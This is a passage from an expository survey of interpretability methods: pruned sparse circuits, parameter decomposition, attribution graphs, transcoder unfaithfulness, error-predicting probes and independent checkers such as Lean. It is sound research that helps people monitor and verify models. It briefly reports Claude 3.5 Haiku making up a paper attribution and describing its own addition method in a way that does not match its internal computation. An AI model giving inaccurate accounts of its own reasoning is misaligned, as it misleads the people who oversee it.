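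Drori tested pruning on a task that makes no sense. In the ordinary version, the model reads the start of a sentence about a named person and continues with "he" or "she". Drori changed the targets to "is" for a man's name and "when" for a woman's. Pruning still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, with about 30 nodes instead of about 10. Nothing in the training text would have taught the model this behaviour, so pruning must have built the circuit from parts that normally do something else.

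Circuits for sensible tasks had similar problems. One attention head attends strongly to the person's name in the full model but equally to every token in the pruned circuit, where it gets the right answer only because the remaining value channels respond to little besides names. Some nodes also changed meaning. One was negative on women's names in the pruned model but positive on men's names in the original.

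The most serious failure was on new sentences. Given "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the model should continue with "him", to match the first name. All the sentences used for pruning named one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person's gender. The full model can't be relying on that shortcut, because it gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 even when both people had the same gender. Drori ran the pruning program 100 times, and 77 runs reached the required loss. Many of those circuits were almost always wrong about same-gender pairs and others were right, although the runs differed only in their random start and the order of the examples.

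Normalisation explains part of this. Removing nodes makes the activations smaller, and the final normalisation step scales them back up, so a few nodes can have the effect of many. When Drori fixed the scaling at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model and worse in another, so rescaling isn't the only problem.

A researcher who works on parameter decomposition replied that the same thing happens there. A program that can remove any set of nodes can get almost any output with very few nodes left by choosing ones whose effects cancel, like the weights 5 and −5 in the previous section. The researcher recommended testing a circuit by removing random subsets of the nodes outside it, or subsets chosen to do as much damage as possible.

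Drori criticizes the pruning program and leaves open whether training with sparse weights is worthwhile. The criticism may also apply less strongly to the original circuits, because Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages. Drori thought in hindsight that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, though ones with about 100 nodes just to choose a pronoun. Gao and colleagues had already conceded that their circuits fail a stricter test, causal scrubbing, which replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with values the node takes on other text. The objection doesn't apply to their prediction about long lists, because they confirmed it in the unpruned model.

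Counting edges can also make a network look simpler than it is. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from DeiT-III, a trained image classifier, and retrained it to recover accuracy. For each of 100 classes, Zhang searched for a small set of nodes that reproduces the model's own decisions about that class. The search limited the rescaling that Drori had identified, and Zhang compared only circuits that agreed equally well with their models.

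Pruning 70% and 90% of the model's weights reduced the number of weights in its circuits by factors of about 3 and 9. Removing the same shares at random would shrink any set of connections by factors of 3.3 and 10, so the circuits were no more concentrated than before. The circuits contained 15.0% of all nodes in the original model and 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more in the pruned models. The original circuits were still important to the model's performance, because restoring the weights that pruning had removed from a class's circuit undid most of the damage to that class.

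The two results don't contradict each other, because Zhang pruned an image model after training, whereas Gao and colleagues trained language models to be sparse. The 16-fold reduction is also measured in edges, so some of it may come from having fewer edges per node rather than from a simpler method of solving the task.

### Splitting a matrix into pieces

Parameter decomposition keeps the trained network and writes each weight matrix as a sum of pieces, chosen so that only a few matter for any one input. For example, a matrix might have the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), and its inputs might always be multiples of (1, 1) or of (1, −1).

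| Matrix | Rows | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | (3, 1) and (1, 3) | (4, 4) | (2, −2) |
| piece A | (2, 2) and (2, 2) | (4, 4) | (0, 0) |
| piece B | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) |
| original with its first weight set to zero | (0, 1) and (1, 3) | (1, 4) | (−1, −2) |

Pieces A and B add up to the original matrix. The weight 3 in the top left corner is 2 from A plus 1 from B, and the 1 beside it is 2 from A minus 1 from B. Because every weight combines a part of A with a part of B, setting one weight to zero changes both outputs, while removing a whole piece changes only one.

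Both pieces are rank-one matrices, which means each reduces its input to a single number, then multiplies a fixed list by that number. Piece A adds the two inputs and multiplies (2, 2) by the sum. Piece B subtracts the second input from the first and multiplies (1, −1) by the difference. Each piece thus reads a single direction in the input and writes to a single direction in the output.

Many other splits add up to the same matrix. For example, we could split it by column into one piece with the rows (3, 0) and (1, 0) and another with the rows (0, 1) and (0, 3). These pieces are also rank-one, but each input involves both of them. A and B give a shorter explanation because each input involves only one.

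Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied this idea to a whole language model. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), is the third in a series. The first, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), introduced the idea of splitting a network's weights into a sum of parts, but each part was as large as the whole network, which took too much memory. The second, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), used rank-one parts instead and tested them by removing some at random. Both methods were demonstrated mainly on toy networks. VPD allows a matrix to have more parts than rows or columns, so it can represent mechanisms that share dimensions.

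### Deciding which pieces an input needs

VPD trains a second network to estimate each piece's causal importance at every position in a text. An importance of 0 means removing the piece, wholly or partly, should leave the model's output unchanged, and an importance of 1 means the piece must be kept. For the input (1, 1), piece A has importance 1 and piece B has importance 0.

Under VPD, removing any combination of unimportant pieces must preserve the network's output. Removing them all at once is not a sufficient test, because two pieces that cancel each other can be removed together without changing the output. Removing only one of them does change it, so VPD counts both as important.

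The same requirement rules out memorisation. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition with a separate piece for every training example, where each piece gives the right output only for its own example. This decomposition would give perfect outputs if only one piece were ever active, but it would reveal nothing about how the network works. It fails as soon as some of the other pieces stay switched on. A good decomposition also lets researchers combine explanations. If the pieces needed for one sentence are active alongside those needed for another, the output should still be right for both.

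There are too many combinations of pieces to test them all, so VPD removes some at random and searches for others that do the most damage. When there are many pieces, the combinations found by searching can do much more damage than the random ones. Suppose there are 10,000 unimportant pieces, half of which raise a score by 0.01 and half of which lower it by 0.01. Removing each piece with a probability of one half typically changes the score by about 0.5, because most of the effects cancel. Removing only the pieces that raise the score lowers it by 50.

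VPD's training loss is a weighted sum of five terms.

| Loss term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| adversarial reconstruction | changes in the output under the most damaging removals found |
| stochastic reconstruction | changes in the output under random removals |
| importance minimality | needing many pieces at one position |
| frequency minimality | pieces that are needed at many positions |
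| leftover size | any difference between a matrix and the sum of its pieces |

The frequency minimality term discourages a single piece, which is a rank-one matrix, from doing two unrelated jobs. A piece can do this by, for instance, doing one job when its reading is positive and another when it is negative. If a piece has importance 1 at n positions in a batch of text, its penalty is n·log₂(1 + n) before averaging. A piece needed at 8 positions has a penalty of about 25, while two separate pieces needed at 4 positions each have a combined penalty of about 19, so splitting the piece lowers the penalty.

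The leftover in the last row is an extra piece that makes the sum exact. VPD treats it as unimportant on every input, so the model should also work without it.

### What the decomposition recovers

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on a varied collection of text. They left out the matrices that convert tokens to activations and activations to token scores. They split the other 24 matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 were in use after training. On average, the model needed about 205 of these 9,972 pieces (2.1%) at each position in a text.

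Keeping only the needed pieces increases the loss on new text. The percentage in the table is how far through its training the original model was when it had the same loss.

| Version of the model | Loss (nats) | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| original | 2.71 | 100% |
| all pieces, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82% |
| unimportant pieces partly removed at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
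| only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The pieces together reproduce the model almost exactly. The short explanations leave out pieces treated as unimportant, and the model they describe is noticeably worse, performing only as well as the original did after about a tenth of its training. Much of what the model learned late in training must therefore depend on the omitted pieces.

Removals chosen to do damage expose a larger weakness. The search for them runs in steps and must use one pattern for a whole batch of text, so it can't tailor the removals to each example. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 nats after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8, so removing pieces labelled as unimportant can make the model much worse than random guessing.

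Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, because tiny amounts of interference from thousands of idle pieces could add up if someone searched long enough for the right combination, as in the example of 10,000. They suggest requiring enough robustness for the removals people are likely to make, but say they don't know how much is needed to combine explanations safely. They also expect that better methods could achieve substantially more than theirs.

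There is better evidence that the pieces are real parts of the model and not products of the procedure. When the researchers gave VPD between half and four times as many pieces, the number it used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders given more features used nearly all of them, splitting broad features into narrower ones. The researchers also asked a language model to pick out an unrelated text mixed in with texts that activated the same piece. Once they ignored pieces with very low importance, the language model did about as well as it did with ordinary transcoders' features. This shows that the pieces respond to coherent kinds of text, but it doesn't show what each piece contributes.

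One small circuit had the fault that Drori found in weight-sparse models. After "< u , v", the original model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Ordinary pruning reduced the computation to 14 pieces that still made the right prediction, but the circuit failed completely under damaging removals of the other pieces. The original model did use parts of this circuit, since removing two of its pieces from the model cut the probability to 0.046. For the same prompt cut off after "u", pruning with damaging removals kept 162 pieces.

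### Editing a piece by hand

If researchers know what a piece reads and writes, they should be able to change its effect without retraining the model. In the two-by-two example, suppose we want (1, −1) to produce (0, 10) and everything else to stay the same. Piece B already reads the right input, so we only change what it writes from (1, −1) to (0, 5). The matrix then has the rows (2, 2) and (7, −3). All four weights have changed, but (1, 1) still produces (4, 4).

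Bushnaq and colleagues edited their language model in this way. They found several pieces that respond to the first character of a text emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to colons elsewhere. They changed the write direction of one of these pieces to the direction that raises the score of the letter "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

They compared the hand edit with LoRA, a standard way to adapt a model by training a small correction to a weight matrix on examples of the wanted behaviour. A LoRA trained on 947 examples made the change with fewer side effects than the hand edit, both near emoticons and in other text. A LoRA trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects than the hand edit near emoticons but more elsewhere. The researchers call their example cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few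 dedicated pieces.

The LoRA results show that a successful edit doesn't require understanding the mechanism, since training did better without any description of it. The hand edit is still evidence about the piece, because the researchers worked out the change from what the piece reads and writes, and the change had the effect they predicted. The strength of this evidence depends on how many edits they could have tried and how specific their prediction was.

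Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) made a more demanding edit in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, using a 12-layer model that completes two common lines of Python, "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". They found separate pieces for the two completions and could erase either completion by removing its pieces, with almost no effect on other text. They then swapped the write directions of two pairs of pieces, after adjusting their scale. The edited model completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", including within ordinary code. Its predictions stayed nearly the same on most other text, including places where it predicted "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons.

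They tried the exchange on only these two pairs, so they didn't select a success from many attempts, and the decomposition wasn't trained to make the exchange work. The result is the strongest evidence so far that such pieces correspond to separate connections in a model. However, Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that short memorised phrases are relatively easy to edit, and that knowledge about the world will probably be harder.

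### Reaching larger models

Decomposing a whole network takes so much computation that no one had published a full VPD of a model larger than the four-layer one. The import lines came from targeted parameter decomposition (tPD), which needs less computation because it finds only the pieces that handle chosen inputs and leaves the rest of each matrix in one large remainder. On the chosen inputs, the method removes whatever amount of the remainder does the most damage, so the pieces have to produce the output without relying on it. On all other text, the remainder stays in place, and training discourages the pieces from interfering.

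The decomposition needs the other text too. When Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the 12-layer model using only the two import lines, the pieces reproduced the completions, but removing any of them badly disrupted predictions on other text. A narrow set of inputs constrains what a piece does on those inputs but leaves its effect on all others arbitrary.

On the four-layer model, they extracted the parts that handle CSS, the language that describes the layout of web pages. This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and gave 1,638 pieces. A model made of those pieces alone diverged from the original by about 0.6 nats on CSS and by 2 or more on every other language they tried. On English text, it tended to repeat "the". Many of the pieces also serve other languages, so removing them all would affect more than CSS. Some are very specific, including one that responds to indentation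 in CSS but not in Python.

Two runs of tPD from different random starts found closely matching pieces for the import lines. When the researchers decomposed the lines separately, 69 of the 77 pieces from the joint run reappeared. The method could still miss mechanisms that duplicate each other, because the pieces need only one of the duplicates to reproduce an output and can leave the others in the remainder.

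*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applies decomposition to a much larger model, Qwen-3-8B, by decomposing only one of its matrices. Its method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), splits the matrix into pieces, pairs each piece with a feature of the activations, and switches it on only when that feature is present. The active pieces have to reproduce the matrix's output. VPD instead learns mainly from changes in the model's final predictions, which give a weaker signal about a matrix many layers earlier.

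Cao and colleagues compared the two methods on one matrix from Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. In an odd-one-out test, ASPD scored 0.62 and VPD scored 0.20, the same as guessing. ASPD's pieces also overlapped much less in the tokens that activated them. However, ASPD leaves out VPD's requirements that the pieces add up to the weights and survive removal in any combination, because including them had mixed or negative effects. ASPD's pieces are thus easier to read, but they lack the constraints meant to make a decomposition faithful. As a partial check, ASPD found pieces for several steps of a known circuit in GPT-2 small without using the labels from the earlier research that worked it out.

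Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) also had trouble applying VPD to existing models. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, they found that the original version didn't reproduce the models well enough for a fair comparison of circuits, but a version trained on a matrix's own output did. Researchers with a competing method may not tune VPD as carefully as its inventors, but two groups found that training on a matrix's own output helped.

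Yan and colleagues' own method approximates a matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. The numbers passed from one to the other act as new units, each connected to only a few inputs and outputs. This applies Gao and colleagues' idea of sparse connections to a model that has already been trained. The method needed less than 1% of the data that competing methods used, and they applied it to single matrices in models of up to 27 billion parameters. They also replaced all 48 attention and hidden-layer matrices in GPT-2 small at once, after retraining the nonzero values.

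Their circuits needed fewer connections than the alternatives at equal accuracy. They tested the circuits by freezing all the unselected units at their averages at once, and an unfaithful circuit can pass this kind of test. They ranked units by estimated importance and kept the highest-ranked ones instead of searching freely for a combination that works, so the risk is smaller than in Drori's experiments.

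### Whether ordinary units are enough

Arora and colleagues found that ordinary hidden units give as sparse a basis as learned features. This challenges the assumption behind all these methods that a network's own units are hard to read. If the finding holds widely, researchers could trace circuits through the units a network already has, without training a second network or decomposing the first.

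Other results are less favourable to ordinary units. In Zhang's image classifier, 15% of the nodes is about 11,000, too many to read for a decision about one class. The 16-fold difference in circuit size between dense and sparse language models also suggests that ordinary units mix computations that training could have kept separate. The studies used different tasks and accepted different amounts of error, so their circuit sizes aren't directly comparable.

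Attention is a separate problem because a single computation can span several heads. In one layer of their model, Bushnaq and colleagues found that attention to recent tokens depends largely on a single pair of pieces, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix, that act across several heads. Removing the query piece greatly reduced this attention, while removing any other query piece had little effect. Someone who studied the heads one at a time would have found several that partly do the same thing and missed the shared mechanism.

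The researcher who replied to Drori also suspected, but had not checked, that recent circuits of ordinary units look small because the effects of the omitted units cancel out. Removing those units in random or deliberately damaging combinations would test this. If the circuit still made the same predictions, the case for replacing ordinary units would be much weaker.

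## Using a network's internals to judge one answer

If researchers could follow how a network reached one answer, they could ask which computation ran, whether that computation is sound, and whether the answer is true, but each question would need different evidence.

A language model completing "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" might first find the state and then its capital. This method is sound because it gives the right capital for any city as long as the stored facts are right. If the model had stored Houston as the capital of Texas, it would reach a wrong answer by the same two steps, and the steps would look no different. The language model Gemma 2 2B has a false fact of this kind. In Arabic, it confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, according to the forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, and the mechanism the post examines still operates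 on this false fact.

An unsound method can also give a right answer. Platzer's rain classifier would label every rainy night correctly even if it only detected darkness.

### Tracing an answer through features

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that lead from a prompt to one output token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one by replacing the model's hidden layers with a cross-layer transcoder. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer and every later one. The researchers keep the original model's attention patterns for the prompt and add back the transcoder's errors as "error nodes", so the rewritten model gives exactly the original output for this prompt.

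The strength of an edge in the graph is the activation of one feature times its virtual weight to another. Suppose a feature receives input from a source with activation 3 and weight 0.5, from another with activation 2 and weight −0.2, and from an error node that contributes 0.3. Its total input is 1.5 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.4, of which the graph can't explain 0.3.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so a program removes the nodes that contribute least. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%. People then group related features by hand. To test the result, they suppress or strengthen a group in the original model and see whether the output changes as expected from the graph.

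Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method to study why Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes makes things up. In conversations with a user, "can't answer" features are active by default, and "known answer" features, which respond to familiar names, suppress them. So the model says that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but declines to name a sport for Michael Batkin, whom it doesn't recognise. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

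They then asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Several of the features for known names and answers were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and were inhibiting the "can't answer" features. Suppressing these known-name and known-answer features strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

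This explains why the model answered when it should have declined, but it doesn't show that the answer is false. The same features were active when the model correctly answered "basketball" for Jordan. Weak activation might be a warning sign, but one error can't establish that. Someone has to check the paper's author list to find out that Karpathy didn't write it.

A graph can give more evidence about whether a method is sound. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the sum at about 92, while another works out the last digit from 6 + 9. Together they give 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had done this, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school, which didn't match the computation in the graph.

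Ameisen and colleagues tested this account by suppressing the features for a number that ends in 6. The model then answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. But when they suppressed the features for a number that ends in 9, the model answered 91, not the 92 expected by the same reasoning.

Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so choosing the one nearest to the estimate gives the right sum whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. An estimate of 92 leads to 95, but an estimate of 89 would lead to 85. The graph for one sum doesn't show how good the estimates are for other sums. Anyone can check this without a graph by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 through the network and comparing its answers with a calculator's.

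In medicine, where there is no such calculator, a graph could be more useful. When Lindsey and colleagues described to the model a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and mildly abnormal liver tests, it suggested asking about visual disturbances. The graph led from her pregnancy and symptoms to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and then to its other signs. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, which would fit a disorder of the bile system. A doctor could assess this reasoning step by step but couldn't learn from it whether the woman has preeclampsia. For a man with signs of heart failure, the model suggested asking about chest pain, and the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether it was comparing diagnoses.

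Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from those successes. A trained reader usually needs one to two hours to get the overall picture from a graph, and longer to test it, which is too slow for checking answers routinely.

Attention causes many of the failures. The method takes attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why a head attended to one place rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that was active just after the letter B of the correct option. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, the step someone judging the answer would want to see. Graphs also omit inactive features by default. The researchers noticed the missing "can't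 answer" features only because they compared questions about known and unknown names.

### Explanations that fit but may be wrong

A graph describes the transcoder, which may not compute its outputs in the same way as the model. The problem is not specific to transcoders, because several explanations can fit the same behaviour. We can see this by combining the two exclusive-or networks from earlier sections into one:

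h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h3 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h4 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = ½·(h1 − 2·h2) + ½·(h3 + h4)

If we count any output above 0.25 as "true", the network is right in all four cases. If we remove h3 and h4, the outputs become 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so every answer is still right. The same happens if we remove h1 and h2 instead. One researcher could report that the network counts its inputs and subtracts a surplus, and another that it detects a difference between them, each with a working circuit as evidence.

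The two circuits make different predictions about new inputs. When both inputs are 0.5, h3 and h4 give 0, which counts as false, but the full network gives 0.5, which counts as true. A stricter test would have exposed the problem earlier, because each circuit reproduces only half the output's size.

Méloux and colleagues (2025) drew attention to the problem that several circuits can fit the same behaviour. The pruned circuits in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* are an example from a language model. Transcoders have to meet a stricter standard than such circuits because they must match the model at every layer. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting. Many different programs sort a list correctly, but two programs whose memory must match after every step are probably sorting the same way.

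Olah built a case where a transcoder goes wrong within a single layer. The original network calculates the absolute value of each number in a list, using ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Transcoders trained on random lists recovered these units almost exactly. Olah then made one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that recognises this list and outputs its answer, although the original network uses the same calculation for every list. Training penalises a transcoder for having many active features, and the memorised solution needs only one for this list, while the ordinary solution needs three.

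Changing the input slightly shows that the network's first output depends only on the first input, while the transcoder's first output also depends on the second and third. When Olah added a penalty for such mismatches, the memorised feature disappeared. He calls the work very preliminary and doesn't expect the transcoder to match the network perfectly in models with superposition.

The 2026 conference paper *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that cross-layer transcoders have an additional incentive to take shortcuts. It uses a two-layer network built by hand to compute (a xor b) and (c xor d). The first layer computes the two exclusive-ors, and a single unit in the second layer checks that both are true. The transcoder reproduced every activation for all 16 possible inputs but never used a feature in the second layer. Four of its features each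 responded to one of the four inputs that make the whole formula true, and wrote the final answer directly. A graph made from this transcoder would therefore show the network's two-step computation as a single step.

The shortcut adds little to the penalty because it uses a feature that is already active to write to later layers. The penalty on a feature grows with the length of its combined output weights. If a feature writes to one layer with weights of length 1, also writing to a later layer with equal strength raises the combined length only to √2, or about 1.41. Activating a separate feature of length 1 in the later layer would bring the total to 2.

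The evidence from real language models is less direct, because nobody knows their true circuits. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to their own layer, didn't have this imbalance, although the researchers trained them in nearly the same way, with all layers together. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the predicted token came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder, but were spread evenly across layers with per-layer ones. Ameisen and colleagues had seen a similar difference on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The per-layer version showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into features in the first layer. They consider this mostly an advantage because it makes the graph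 easier to read, but they acknowledge that it could hide real steps.

A transcoder that matches a model's outputs may still get the steps wrong. Without error nodes to correct it, the largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for a small 18-layer model gave the same next token as the model on 50% of test prompts. They chose prompts that the model got right without being very confident. For a different model with 0.6 billion parameters, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement and rules out a poor transcoder as the reason certain circuits seemed to be missing. That conclusion is too strong, because the transcoder for the hand-built network matched its outputs perfectly and still left out a step.

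Experiments on the original model are better evidence. Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. One layer after a change, the rewritten model also responded much like the original, but the differences grew over later layers. Short steps in a graph therefore deserve more confidence than long chains.

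How much an unfaithful explanation matters depends on what the explanation is for. In a discussion of the hand-built network, one commenter cared about unfaithful explanations only if they predict the wrong behaviour on new inputs. Someone replied that two methods of multiplication can agree on every input and still be different methods. The commenter's standard seems right for judging answers, because a false account of the steps does harm when it leads someone to trust the network on inputs where it fails. But someone who wants to know whether a model calculated an answer or remembered it needs an explanation that describes the method the model used.

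### Training a probe to predict errors

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether the model's answer is right, without needing an explanation. Kadavath and colleagues tried one on proprietary models in 2022, and much of the later work tested whether activations reveal if a complete statement is true.

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) read a model's activations at the last token of a question, before the model has written anything. They then let the model answer and mark its answer against an answer key. Subtracting the average activations for questions the model got wrong from the average for questions it got right gives a direction. A new question's score is the position of its activations along that direction, measured from the midpoint between the two averages.

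With two activations, the averages might be (4, 2) for right answers and (1, −2) for wrong ones. The direction is (3, 4), with length 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 0). A new question with activations (3, 1) differs from the midpoint by (0.5, 1), so its score is (0.5·3 + 1·4)/5 = 1.1, which puts it on the side of the right answers. The researchers repeat the procedure at different layers and keep the one that works best on questions reserved for this purpose, usually a layer in the second half of the model.

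They trained probes for six models on general trivia and tested them on other subjects. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model gets right scores higher than one it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Model | Trivia | Birth years | Countries of cities | Olympic medals | Simple arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
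| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.58 |

On trivia itself, a classifier that saw only the text of the question beat the probe for five of the six models, but the probe nearly always transferred better to other subjects. This suggests that the activations contain information about the particular model, not just about which questions are hard. On simple arithmetic, though, the 70-billion-parameter Llama's own stated confidence did better than the probe, at 0.91.

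The last column shows that the probe performs close to chance on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models represent factual and arithmetical correctness differently, but that doesn't fit well with the probe's good results on simple sums. Another possibility is that success on a multi-step problem depends on computation the model hasn't yet done when the probe reads its activations.

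Reasoning also makes probing harder in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which tests probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that can reason at length before answering. At the highest reasoning setting, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 for predicting whether the majority of five attempts would be right. A probe with a hidden layer of 256 ReLU units reached 0.76, so the activations still contained useful information that no single direction captured well.

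A probe that reads only the question gives the same score whatever the model goes on to answer. To compare several answers to one question, researchers have to read activations after the answer too. *LUMOS* (2026) pairs each question with one correct answer and one incorrect answer, preferably a mistake the model itself made, then trains a classifier for each layer on the activations at the last token. The choice of pairs matters because, as *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) finds, the usual direction mostly marks whether a text is an answer at all. A direction built to contrast correct and incorrect answers, using only 50 sets of examples, reached an AUROC of 0.693, which was well above the result from the model's word probabilities but still far from reliable.

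It isn't clear that any of these probes detects correctness itself. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on single subjects, the probes' directions were mostly at right angles to one another, so some probes had probably learned clues specific to their subject. The probe trained on trivia looks more like a measure of familiarity. Among Mistral 7B's right answers about birth years, those for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. Questions that models answered with "I don't know" had especially low scores. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers put the birth of A. A. Milne, who wrote *Winnie-the-Pooh*, in 1892 instead of 1882. Milne's name, like Karpathy's, is familiar, but that doesn't guarantee the model has the right fact.

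The same list of examples gives 1962 as the correct birth year of the painter Kazimir Malevich, who died in 1935. A probe learns to predict what the answer key marks as right, so it also learns the key's errors.

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) combines probes with attribution graphs. Its hypothesis is that sound and faulty reasoning produce differently shaped graphs, so it looks for patterns in a graph's shape that predict a faulty reasoning step. A person doesn't have to read each graph, but the predictor still has to be trained on examples that someone has already marked as right or wrong.

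### How many flagged answers are wrong

Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms if errors are rare. The table shows how a detector that flags 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones would perform on 1,000 answers.

| Right answers | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Share of flagged answers that are wrong | Share of unflagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
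| 800 (80%) | 180 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 69% | 2.7% |
| 990 (99%) | 9 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 8% | 0.1% |

The detector is equally good in both rows. In the second row, there are so many right answers that the tenth it wrongly flags far outnumber the errors. A user who rejected every flagged answer would throw away 11 right answers for each wrong one.

The probes in the previous table are less accurate than this detector. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.80 and its scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. To catch 90% of the wrong answers, it would also have to flag about 54% of the right ones. About 30% of the flagged answers would be wrong if 80% of all answers were right, but fewer than 2% would be wrong if 99% of all answers were right.

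AUROC doesn't show this, because it depends only on how the scores rank right answers against wrong ones, not on how many there are of each. It also doesn't determine where to set the threshold for flagging an answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set no threshold, did not convert their scores into probabilities, and calculated AUROC separately for each subject. A probe could rank questions well within both cities and medals but give consistently higher scores to one subject, so a threshold chosen for cities might flag nearly every question about medals or almost none.

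Flagging answers can still be useful when most flagged answers are right, as long as they are checked rather than rejected. When 99% of answers are right, checking the 108 answers flagged by the more accurate detector would find nine of the ten errors, while checking 108 at random would find about one.

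## Checking an answer or an action by independent means

Flagging a doubtful answer is useful only if someone can then determine whether it is right. For some questions, they can use a checker, which is a procedure that tests the answer without relying on the network that gave it. The checker accepts or rejects the answer without anyone having to interpret the network's weights.

This works best when checking is much easier than finding. The earlier example, 8051 = 83 × 97, takes one multiplication to check. Finding the factors by trial division, which means dividing 8051 by each prime in turn until one leaves no remainder, takes 23 divisions. The difference grows enormously with larger numbers. Multiplying two 300-digit primes by the school method takes 90,000 one-digit multiplications, while a search through all the primes of up to 300 digits could take about 10^297 divisions. Faster methods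 exist, but much of today's encryption relies on their being too slow to factor such large numbers.

Even this checker needs an exact definition of a correct answer. If it only checks the product, it will accept 1 × 8051, so it must also require both factors to be greater than 1. If the network answers that a number has no such factors, there is nothing to multiply, so the claim needs a different kind of check.

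### What Lean checks in a proof

A written proof is harder to check than the product of two numbers. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents attempts by the company's model at ten research-level problems and notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. A computer can do part of the checking if someone first writes the proof in Lean, a programming language.

In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof is an object of that type. For example, a proof of "A and B" is a pair that contains a proof of A and a proof of B. To prove "if A and B, then B and A", we write a function that takes such a pair and reverses it. Lean's kernel, a fairly small program at the core of the system, works out the function's type and compares it with the statement. If the function returned the pair unchanged, the kernel would reject it, because the result would have a proof of A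 where the statement requires a proof of B. A research proof may contain many thousands of such functions, and the kernel checks them all by the same few rules.

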